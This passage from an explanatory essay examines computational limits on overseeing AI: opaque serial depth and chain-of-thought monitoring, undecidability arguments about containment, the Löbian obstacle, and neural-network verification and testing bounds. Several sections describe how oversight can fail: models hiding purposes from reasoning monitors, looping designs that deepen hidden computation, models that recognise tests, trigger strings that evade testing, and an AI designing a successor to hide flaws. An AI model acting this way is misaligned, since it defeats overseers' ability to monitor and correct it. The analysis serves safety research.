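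The formula also leaves out most of the computation for a short prompt. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion operations for a 17-token prompt in a small Llama model. In that model d is 3,072, so N² × d is less than a million. Most of the operations come from multiplying by the model's three billion weights.

A more basic problem is that Sikka and Sikka count only the computation in one pass, while an agent makes a new pass for every token it writes. They discuss reasoning models briefly, say they intend to analyse them more rigorously later, and give two reasons to doubt that written reasoning helps. The first is that each step has the same limit as before, which is true, but the Turing machine construction shows that simple steps are enough if there are enough of them. The second is that real models have too few tokens for many complex tasks. This is a constraint, but a larger token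 budget relaxes it, and no computer of any kind can take 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Agents can also use tools. Sikka and Sikka calculate that, without bounds or shortcuts, checking whether a tour of 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. A method from the 1960s that reuses the best routes through smaller sets of cities takes about 4 × 10⁸ steps. An agent that can run code could write a program that uses this method and have the answer within minutes. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model can.

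The theorem is still a reason not to expect an immediate answer to a question that requires a long calculation. Agents may also fail at complex tasks for other reasons, such as small errors that accumulate over many steps, but the theorem can't be used to predict how often they will.

### Possible weights and trained weights

An upper bound such as TC0 applies to a transformer regardless of how it is trained. Positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them, for the reasons given in the discussion of learning from data. A theorem that transformers with long chains of thought can solve every problem in P therefore does not imply that a particular model will solve any of them.

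In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments on connectivity, a path from the starting point to the correct destination proves the answer. Some chains of thought contained such a path but were so short that models trained on them did barely better than guessing. To write the shortest path directly, a model has to choose the right branch at each fork without writing down the search. In the same experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning gradually wrote longer chains.

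### Opaque serial depth

In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued that this limit can help people supervise AI. If a task takes more sequential steps than one pass allows, a transformer has to write out some of its intermediate results, where a person or another program may detect signs of a harmful plan.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turned this argument into a measurement. It describes a model's computation as a circuit in which each gate takes at most two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. Adding eight numbers has a depth of 3, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one.

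The calculated circuit depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds 20. These are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might perform the same computation, and finding the shallowest is probably intractable.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a stricter rule for what counts as a readable point. The model must have learned to produce the tokens by imitating text or other material that people understand, and developers must not have added new kinds of output or retrained it to treat the tokens as another sort of data. For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

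L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

where L is the number of layers and S the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, this comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling d adds only 240, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly added sequential computation by letting models write more. One advantage of depth is that a company can calculate it before training a model, whereas testing how well people can monitor the model's reasoning requires the model itself.

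### What readable steps do not guarantee

A low depth limits how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing it out, but it does not guarantee that the written reasoning is honest or complete. A model that has to write out a long calculation may still be able to leave out its purpose. A pass with a depth of several thousand can also do a lot, especially because it runs so many calculations in parallel, and nobody knows how much depth a harmful plan would need.

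The text may also be hard to understand. The chain that imitates a Turing machine contains every step, but a reader would see only a list of states, symbols and moves. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable points even if later training garbles the text, because otherwise no one could calculate the depth in advance. Requiring the text to stay legible might not help, since developers could then train models to write clean English that no longer reflects their reasoning.

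Some evidence suggests that existing models' written reasoning is informative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models struggled to hide the behaviour a monitor was meant to detect while doing tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues cite a test from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which researchers trained an earlier version of the model on reasoning the model wrote later. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, a separate study found that rewording a model's reasoning could moderately reduce its performance. More capable models may also behave differently.

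### Designs that would remove the limit

The safety argument depends on the text being the only route from the last layer back to the first. Some experimental models feed their internal numbers back to the first layer instead of writing a token. If a model with a depth of 5,000 took 1,000 such steps, its opaque depth would be five million. A model that stored its internal numbers in a permanent memory could keep building on them beyond the length of any one text.

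Looping, which means repeating a pass through the model's layers, increases the depth of the computation in proportion to the number of loops. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so looping log₂ n times would make the computation about 20 times deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal recommend research on looping because it adds sequential computation without the delay of writing tokens, but it also leaves people with less of the model's reasoning to read.

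Other designs are harder to classify. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable. If they don't, that figure is multiplied by roughly the number of rounds, usually 12 to 16 and at most 48. Sheffield and colleagues don't count them as readable, because the model passes other internal numbers along with each draft.

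According to Sheffield and colleagues, the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Some reports suggest that Astra uses looping. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues reply that the models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They consider greater depth a plausible reason that Astra is harder to monitor, but the public evidence does not establish this.

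## Does undecidability rule out a proof that an AI is safe?

Undecidability does not rule out building a capable AI together with a proof that this particular AI is safe. Several researchers argue that computability theory puts such proofs out of reach for advanced AI, but the theorem they rely on shows only that no single method can judge every program correctly. A proof would offer more than reading a model's written reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan but can't guarantee that there is none. It can cover every input, including those nobody has tested.

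### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and the theorem covers only properties that depend solely on the outputs a program gives for its inputs. It applies to "never outputs a password" but not to "has fewer than a hundred lines", which concerns the program's text and can be decided by counting.

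The proof uses the halting problem. Let S be the property, and let N be a program that runs forever without any output. Because S is non-trivial, there is a program Q that has S if N lacks it, or lacks S if N has it. To find out whether a program p halts on an input i, write a new program that does the following with any input y:

1. It runs p on i and discards the result.
2. If that ever finishes, it runs Q on y and gives Q's output.

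If p halts on i, the new program computes the same thing as Q. If p runs forever, step 2 never begins, and the new program computes the same thing as N. A method that decided S would tell these two cases apart and so solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

### A program that does harm if another program halts

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this construction to safety. Its program HaltHarm takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then harms people, so it does harm exactly when T halts on I. If a checker could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people, it could solve the halting problem.

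"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends the undecidability result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, that the state of the world may give it any program as input, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise, and concludes that no algorithm can provide such a strategy.

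*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, called containment impossible. The 2021 version calls "total containment" impossible and adds that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

### All programs and one program

The undecidability theorem is about all programs, but engineers need to know whether one particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable.

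One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples, the busy beaver, has since illustrated the point. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts from a blank tape and writes as many symbols before halting as any machine of its size can. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, the longest-running five-state machine known to halt ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof and showed that no five-state machine that halts runs for longer. But the difficulty grows quickly with the number of states. One six-state machine runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it halts.

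CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since engineers could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but chooses which ones to run for reasons others can partly anticipate.

Even a machine that runs arbitrary programs can block their actions. A web browser runs whatever scripts a page contains, and no method can predict what every script will compute. But the browser can refuse every script's request to read the user's files, and proving that it does requires examining only the part of the browser that handles requests.

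Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from undecidability in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They argue that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI because Gödel's and Turing's theorems imply that such systems will behave unpredictably. But a system can behave well even if no general method can establish that it will. For example, HaltHarm is harmless whenever T runs forever, even if nobody can prove that it does. The paper also reports ten debates among language models, in which open models changed their opinions more readily than proprietary ones. This is evidence about how easily models influence one another, not about whether alignment is possible.

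### Methods that reject some safe programs

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that the control strategy must permit every harmless action. Without that requirement, the theorem is much less of an obstacle. For example, a checker that rejects every program never passes a harmful one. Rice's theorem implies that any checker that always answers and never passes a harmful program must also reject some safe ones. If such a checker may reject programs whose safety it cannot determine, it does not need the small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues consider unavoidable.

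Programmers use checkers like this every day. A type checker makes sure, before a program runs, that it will never do things like add a number to a word. Consider the expression

1 + (if n × n ≥ 0 then 2 else "two")

where n is a whole number. Its value is always 3, because squares are never negative. A typical type checker rejects it anyway, because it requires both alternatives to be numbers and does not work out which one the program will use. The programmer then has to write the expression differently.

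Total programming languages, such as Agda, go further and accept only programs that always halt. Agda accepts a function that calls itself if each call is on a smaller part of the input, since the calls must eventually end. It would reject a direct translation of the rule "halve n if it is even, replace it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stop at 1", because nobody has proved that this process stops for every starting number.

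By another diagonal argument, every total language leaves out some programs that always halt. If f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on are all the functions from numbers to numbers that the language can express, calculating fₙ(n) + 1 always finishes, but no program in the language does it for every n. Such a language can still express most everyday calculations.

Engineers can also prove detailed claims about substantial programs. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof, which a computer checked, had about 200,000. An operating system runs arbitrary programs, including HaltHarm, but the team didn't have to predict what those programs would do because they proved how seL4 responds to any request a program might make.

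Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that a machine restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics and poverty. This is a claim about engineering, and computability theory doesn't settle it. The record so far supports them, since nobody has built a system with the abilities of a leading language model and proved that it is safe in general. Developers produce language models by training, which selects for performance and not for how easily the model's properties can be proved.

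### Programs with a deadline

Whether a program does harm within a fixed number of steps is decidable, because one can run it in isolation for that many steps and observe the result. Rice's theorem does not apply, because it covers only properties of the function a program computes, and two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. One can even check all inputs, because a program can read at most k symbols in k steps, and there are only finitely many possible sequences of those symbols.

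*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always finishes. A language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, but developers can stop it after a set number of tokens. An agent that calls the model in a loop may also run forever unless developers limit the number of iterations.

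For a network whose inputs have L bits, one could in principle check all 2^L inputs. Melo and colleagues prefer a filter. They assume a judge function J, which takes an input and an output and says whether the output is acceptable. The system works as follows:

1. The network calculates an output.
2. If J approves the output, the system releases it.
3. Otherwise, the system releases a default output that J is known to approve.

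Every output the system releases therefore satisfies J, whatever the network has learned. Both the network and J must halt, or the system may release nothing. The design also requires an acceptable default for every input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car travelling at high speed may have no safe default.

Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This requires a further limit, such as a fixed input size or a single deadline for all inputs. Without such a limit, a program could take a number n, run another program, T, for n steps, do harm if T has halted by then, and then stop. This program halts on every input, but some input leads to harm exactly if T halts. No method can decide whether T halts for every T, so no method can decide whether every program of this kind is harmless.

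They also suggest a utility function in which the penalty for taking time eventually exceeds any possible reward. That would give an agent a reason to stop, but unlike a counter outside the agent's control, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will.

### Harm outside the program

The proof that the filter works is only as useful as J, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining J is the main practical difficulty, which they leave unsolved. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work seems harmless, but if a new pathogen later turned out to depend on a similar interaction, the same ability could help someone make a weapon. Whether the output is harmful depends on facts about the world that may not be available to J.

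Großmann supports the view that no general procedure can certify alignment in open-ended conditions. But he adds that the impossibility results concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. He also argues that people disagree about what AI should be aligned with, that their values change, and that AI may help change them.

A program can also cause harm after it has halted. For example, it could copy T to a rented server, with instructions to do something harmful if T ever halts. The program may finish within a second, but whether it causes harm depends on whether T halts. J could avoid having to predict T by preventing any unapproved code from leaving the system, but like a type checker, it would then block many harmless actions. A similar rule is harder to find for messages to people, who may act on them years later.

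Proofs about the physical world also depend on assumptions about it. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as specified. But researchers showed in 2014 that, on many memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows of memory can change data in neighbouring rows, even data that a program has been proved never to write to. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues more broadly that an agent trying to prove claims about its environment must assume some probabilities for what it observes, so its proofs are no more reliable than statistical estimates based on the same assumptions. Proof is more useful for claims about the software itself, where it can exclude whole types of error.

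### Agents that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked, at least in principle. He objects to Melo and colleagues' proposal because an AI that rewrites itself needs a guarantee that also covers whatever it becomes. He cites a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, only rules out a general method that handles every case. Many individual statements can still be proved for structures of every finite size, such as the statement that every finite queue has someone at the front.

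The main new theorem in Gumbau Mezquita's paper concerns self-modification, which he represents as a rule that turns any program into its next version. A change preserves a program's status if the program stays safe or stays unsafe. He assumes that the rule preserves the status of some programs but makes at least one safe program unsafe. Rice's theorem then shows that no method can decide, for every program, whether the change preserves its status. He concludes that even someone who knows the current version is safe can't generally determine whether the next one will be. He also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

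This conclusion does not follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, "safe" means giving an answer for every input, and the rule produces a program that gives an answer for at most one input. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe therefore knows that the next one won't be. The question is undecidable in this example only because we may not know whether the current version is safe. With other rules, it is undecidable even for someone who does know, for example if the next version does harm exactly when a program stored in the current version halts.

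Designers can avoid this with, for example, a rule that lets an agent adopt a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety that a fixed checker accepts. If the axioms behind the proofs are sound, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem does not apply, and the agent can keep changing. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting the rule can escape the theorem, but he thinks this sacrifices generality, because the agent has to give up safe improvements that it can't prove safe.

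Some of his other assumptions are also questionable. He counts a program that never answers as unsafe, which is odd for a safety property. Rice's theorem would give the same result without that assumption, though. He also assumes that the next version depends only on what the current version computes, whereas a real agent would probably edit its own code.

The paper also proves that certain verifiers can be fooled at every stage of an agent's development. If a verifier checks only a program's outputs on finitely many inputs, anyone who knows those inputs can write a program that behaves well on them and badly on the rest. This seriously limits testing, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code. Such a verifier can prove, for example, that a program that doubles an integer always outputs an even number.

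### The Löbian obstacle

We might also expect a self-improving agent to decide for itself whether to trust its next version. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical difficulty with this, now called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, from a set of axioms A, that the action is safe. Its next action would be to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

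To approve the successor in advance, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The successor will take only actions that it has proved safe from A, so the agent needs to prove, for each possible action, "if A proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". Löb's theorem limits when the agent can prove this, even though the statement seems obvious. As stated in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the theorem is that if a system at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. So unless its axioms are contradictory, the agent can prove the required statement only for actions that it could already prove safe. It would have to work through the successor's decisions one by one, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

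The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if A proves L, then X". Such sentences exist in any system that can express arithmetic. Assume that A proves "if X is provable, then X". The following argument can then be carried out from the axioms A:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the fact that L is provable is itself provable, and combining it with L gives a proof of X.
2. By assumption, if X is provable, then X. So if L is provable, then X.
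3. This is what L says, so we have proved L.
4. Since L is now provable, X follows from step 2.

If X is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that even before the agent changes anything, it can't confirm that its reasoning is sound.

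An agent could use stronger axioms than its successor. If it assumes that everything provable from a set of axioms A is true, it can trust a successor that reasons from A alone. But that successor could trust only an agent with still weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Another option is to restrict which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

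The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successors. But if its designers accept that everything A proves is true, they can conclude that every agent in the series acts safely, as long as each one follows the rule. They could then build the rule into the system permanently instead of asking each agent to approve it. An agent can also check any particular proof its successor gives it, but it can't trust all of the successor's proofs in advance.

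The same difficulty affects many formal models of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several models widely used in game theory, computer science and philosophy become contradictory if agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. It proposes two alternative logics that avoid the contradictions.

Most current AI systems do not decide what to do by proving theorems, and the obstacle may not matter for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with this observation and sketches conditions under which expected-utility maximisers would preserve their properties when they modify themselves. Such an agent doesn't need to be certain about its successor, but small doubts can add up over many generations. If each of a thousand rewrites has an independent 0.1% chance of going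 wrong, the probability that all of them go well is about 37%.

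## What does it cost to verify or predict a finite AI system?

Every AI system built so far is finite, so despite Rice's theorem, a long enough search would settle any precise question about its outputs, but that search can take too long to be practical.

### Checking a network on every input

Most of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. If the total is positive, the unit is "on" and passes the total to the next layer. Otherwise it is "off" and passes 0. A verification problem is to determine whether any input in a given region produces an output that violates a given property.

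Katz, Barrett and colleagues report in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete. Running the network on an input quickly shows whether that input breaks the property, but finding one that does may take a long search. Confirming that no such input exists is coNP-complete.

They tested 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. If we fix which ReLUs are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can check that case quickly. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

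One can prove that the problem is hard by building a network out of a logical formula. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "p or q or not r", it has a unit that computes

max(0, r − p − q)

This is 1 when r is true and p and q are false, which is the only way to violate the clause, and 0 otherwise. Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so for each input x the network calculates x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network outputs the sum of all these terms. Some input makes the sum 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast verifier could solve satisfiability quickly.

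Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem stays NP-complete even if no layer has more than four units.

A verifier can often rule out most of the patterns without checking them one by one. Suppose a unit's total is 2x − y + 3, where x and y lie between 0 and 1. The total is then between 2 and 5, so the unit is always on. The verifier has to split the problem into two cases only for units that could be either on or off, and a smaller region of inputs leaves fewer of them. With 20 such units there are about a million cases. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that an ACAS Xu network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units in total.

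### How far the tools have come

Developers of these tools compete every year on a common set of problems. The competition grew from eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams and 30 sets in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It calculates bounds for whole layers at once on graphics processors and splits a problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, settled 3,108.

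The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. The problems set for it, like most of the others, are local, meaning that each concerns whether any small change to the pixels of one image, sometimes to a single pixel, changes the network's answer. A proof covers a vast number of inputs, but they all look almost the same. There is no comparable problem about stop signs in general, because nobody has a formula for "every picture of a stop sign".

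The problems that cover all possible situations involve much smaller systems. In one set, the task is to determine whether a controller keeps a machine safe from every starting state, where the machine's state consists of two to six numbers.

Training a network so that a tool can prove its robustness also tends to reduce its accuracy. One network in the competition was trained to be verifiable on small colour images when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255. It classifies 57% of test images correctly, but a leading verifier could prove the answer robust for only 35%. Across six such networks, 5% of the problems were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

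The competition includes only small transformers. Its image transformers for this kind of problem have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. One set of problems involves language, including questions to a medical chatbot, but a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only a small network that classifies those lists. The proof does not establish whether the language model produced suitable numbers.

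Checking a language model itself on every prompt would take far more computation. A verifier that can only submit prompts and read the answers may have to try every possible one, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. A verifier that can inspect the weights may need less computation, but not always. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that verifying even simple properties of one idealised type of transformer is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. The problem is therefore provably outside P.

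A verifier is also a program, so it may have bugs. Eight of the tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, and one of them did so 955 times. The organisers hope to require proofs in future that a separate program can check.

### Systems with memory

A controller or an agent usually carries information from one step to the next. Suppose it has n bits of memory, and a circuit computes the new contents from the old contents and the latest input. Deciding whether it can ever reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete, and is essentially the same problem as finding a plan in a compactly described world. The memory has 2ⁿ possible states, about 10³⁰ for 100 bits, and the system may reach a forbidden one only after an extremely long run. Großmann notes that checking a finite system against a specification in linear temporal logic,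 a language for statements like "every request eventually gets an answer", is also PSPACE-complete.

Bournez and colleagues study a network that feeds its output back into itself and whose memory is four numbers with unlimited digits. They ask whether the network can reach a given region within T steps. The problem is NP-complete if T is written as a row of T marks. It is NEXP-complete if T is written in ordinary digits, because a short input can then specify a very long run (13 digits are enough for a trillion steps). With no time limit, the problem is undecidable.

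The problem is undecidable because the numbers have unlimited digits, which let one number store a Turing machine's whole tape. Bournez and colleagues write each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, in base 4. Numbers that start with 1 are at most ½ and numbers that start with 3 are at least ¾, and this gap lets the network read the first symbol reliably. On a real computer, four 32-bit numbers hold 128 bits, so the network has at most 2¹²⁸ states and the problem is decidable.

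A verifier can avoid following a long run step by step by finding an invariant, a statement that stays true after every step if it was true before. Suppose the memory is a number h that starts at 0, and each step replaces it with h/2 + x, where the input x lies between 0 and 1. If h is at most 2, the next value is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2, so h never exceeds 2, however long the system runs. Without the invariant, checking 1,000 steps would mean verifying a network 1,000 times as deep.

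Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, built a tool that searches for invariants automatically and was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. The worst case is still hard, because a safe system may have no simple invariant that shows it is safe.

### The "Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint, argues from results of this kind that nobody can verify the safety of highly capable AI. Yao makes four assumptions:

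1. A capable system is highly expressive, meaning that it can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a set of m inputs, where m grows with capability.
2. A system counts as safe only if no input at all leads to catastrophe.
3. A higher error rate never lowers the risk.
4. Society tolerates less and less error as systems grow more powerful, so the permitted error rate approaches zero.

The paper's computational theorem is that verifying safety is then coNP-complete. The proof turns a formula with m variables into a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. This policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding whether a formula has that property is coNP-complete.

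The construction is sound, but it doesn't depend on high expressiveness. A small ReLU network can compute such a formula, so the hardness applies to modest systems too, with no capability threshold. The proof also uses more than the definition provides, because a formula with m variables has 2^m possible inputs, not m. Without the expressiveness condition, the result is close to the one Katz and colleagues stated in 2017.

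Yao claims that the hardness extends to any realistic error tolerance, such as one failure in a billion. The proof covers only tolerances below 2^(−m), where m is the number of variables in the formula, because a formula that fails on a single assignment gives an error rate of 2^(−m). One in a billion is about 2^(−30), so at that tolerance the proof applies to formulas with at most 29 variables. An ordinary computer can try all of their roughly 540 million assignments in seconds. For a formula with 100 variables, the proof requires a tolerance below about 10^(−30). The argument needs the fourth assumption to extend to tolerances that small, which are far stricter than any safety standard requires.

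Yao considers the objection that worst cases may not matter, and replies that a capable system with bad aims will search for the inputs on which safeguards fail. Every deployment would then become a worst case. This is a good reason to worry about rare inputs, but the theorem's worst case is a policy that is hard to verify, and clever behaviour after deployment doesn't make a policy harder to verify beforehand. The reply is stronger if the AI helps to design its successor, since it could choose a design that hides its flaws. Even so, developers could refuse to deploy any system that their verifier doesn't approve.

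### Predicting a program without running it

Verification covers all inputs. Predicting what a program will do with one known input never takes more computation than running the program, but the time hierarchy theorem shows that no general method takes much less.

No method can predict, for every program and every large number t, what the program will output within t steps while using only about √t steps itself. If one existed, the machine in the theorem's proof, which simulates a program on that program's own text and then gives the opposite answer, could use the method instead of the simulation. For t equal to a trillion, the machine would need only about a million steps, so when given its own text it would finish long before the limit and output the opposite of what the method predicted.

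Many programs do have shortcuts. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 10¹⁸ takes 10¹⁸ additions, while the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the answer in three operations. Even if there is no shortcut to the exact output, some facts about it may be easy to predict. For example, the order of a pack of cards may be hard to predict after a trillion complicated shuffles, but the pack will still contain the same 52 cards.

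The theorem is a minor obstacle to predicting a language model's answer to a given prompt, because developers can run a copy with the same random numbers and read the answer before anyone acts on it. Predicting which prompts the model will receive is harder. An agent's later inputs depend on how people and other machines respond to its earlier actions, and developers can't simulate those responses exactly.

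### Moves and results

Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program by making those moves. An amateur therefore can't predict the moves of a much better player, but he can still predict the result. If one player's Elo rating is 800 points above the other's, the stronger player should score about 99%, which anyone can calculate without understanding the game. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this combination of unpredictable moves and a predictable result Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincing characters much more intelligent than himself.

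To predict an agent's results, we need to know what it is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. Even then, we can predict only the results it aims at. We can be confident that a good route planner will find a fast route, but to predict whether the route passes a school, we would need to predict the individual turns. For a powerful agent, much of the possible harm lies in such side effects or in a goal its developers have misjudged.

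Evidence of ability can also mislead. In 2023 researchers reported training a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by steering them into positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo had earned its excellent record against opponents who had not looked for such positions.

### What testing can establish

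Testing replaces certainty about every input with a bound on how often the system fails. Suppose it fails with probability p in each independent trial. The probability that n trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

which is 5% when pn is about 3. If n trials produce no failures, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. A single failure in those three million raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

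Yao makes the same point about training, where a system needs at least about 1/p examples to encounter a disaster of probability p. He concludes that such data are often practically impossible to obtain, which is true of real disasters. Simulated trials can be plentiful, however, because software is easy to copy. If each trial takes an hour, one copy of an agent would need 342 years to run three million trials, but 10,000 copies working in parallel would need less than two weeks.

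Whether the bound is good enough depends on how many requests the system handles. At one failure per million requests, a system that handles a billion requests a day fails a thousand times a day.

Sampling is often the only feasible way to measure a failure rate. Calculating the exact share of inputs on which a network violates a property is #P-hard, as *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so it is at least as hard as counting all the satisfying assignments of a formula, which is widely believed to be harder than finding one. Random trials give an approximate answer, and the number of trials needed does not depend on the number of parameters in the network.

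The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the trials. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain random string of 30 letters, three million ordinary prompts will almost certainly not reveal the problem, but someone who knows the string can trigger it every time. A user who searches for weaknesses also draws from a very different distribution, as KataGo's opponent did.

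Testing an AI system may change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If a model can recognise a test, no number of trials can bound its failure rate outside the test.

### Heuristic arguments

Proofs often require too much computation, and tests can't find very rare failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has been looking for a method between the two. It studies heuristic arguments, a way to estimate how a system behaves from its internal structure by treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise.

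Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. Treating "N is prime" and "N + 2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 2. The two are not independent. If N is odd, N + 2 is also odd, which makes such pairs more common, while divisibility by 3 and by larger primes makes them somewhat less common. Correcting for these effects raises the estimate to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

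Suppose an AI model does something catastrophic only if 20 internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for half of all inputs. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate is about one in a million. A few hundred trials are enough to check how often each condition holds, while bounding the failure rate directly takes about three million. But if the conditions come in ten pairs that always agree, the true rate is about one in a thousand. The accuracy of a heuristic argument depends on how well it accounts for such correlations. Discovering another correlation can overturn its estimate, but would not overturn a valid proof.

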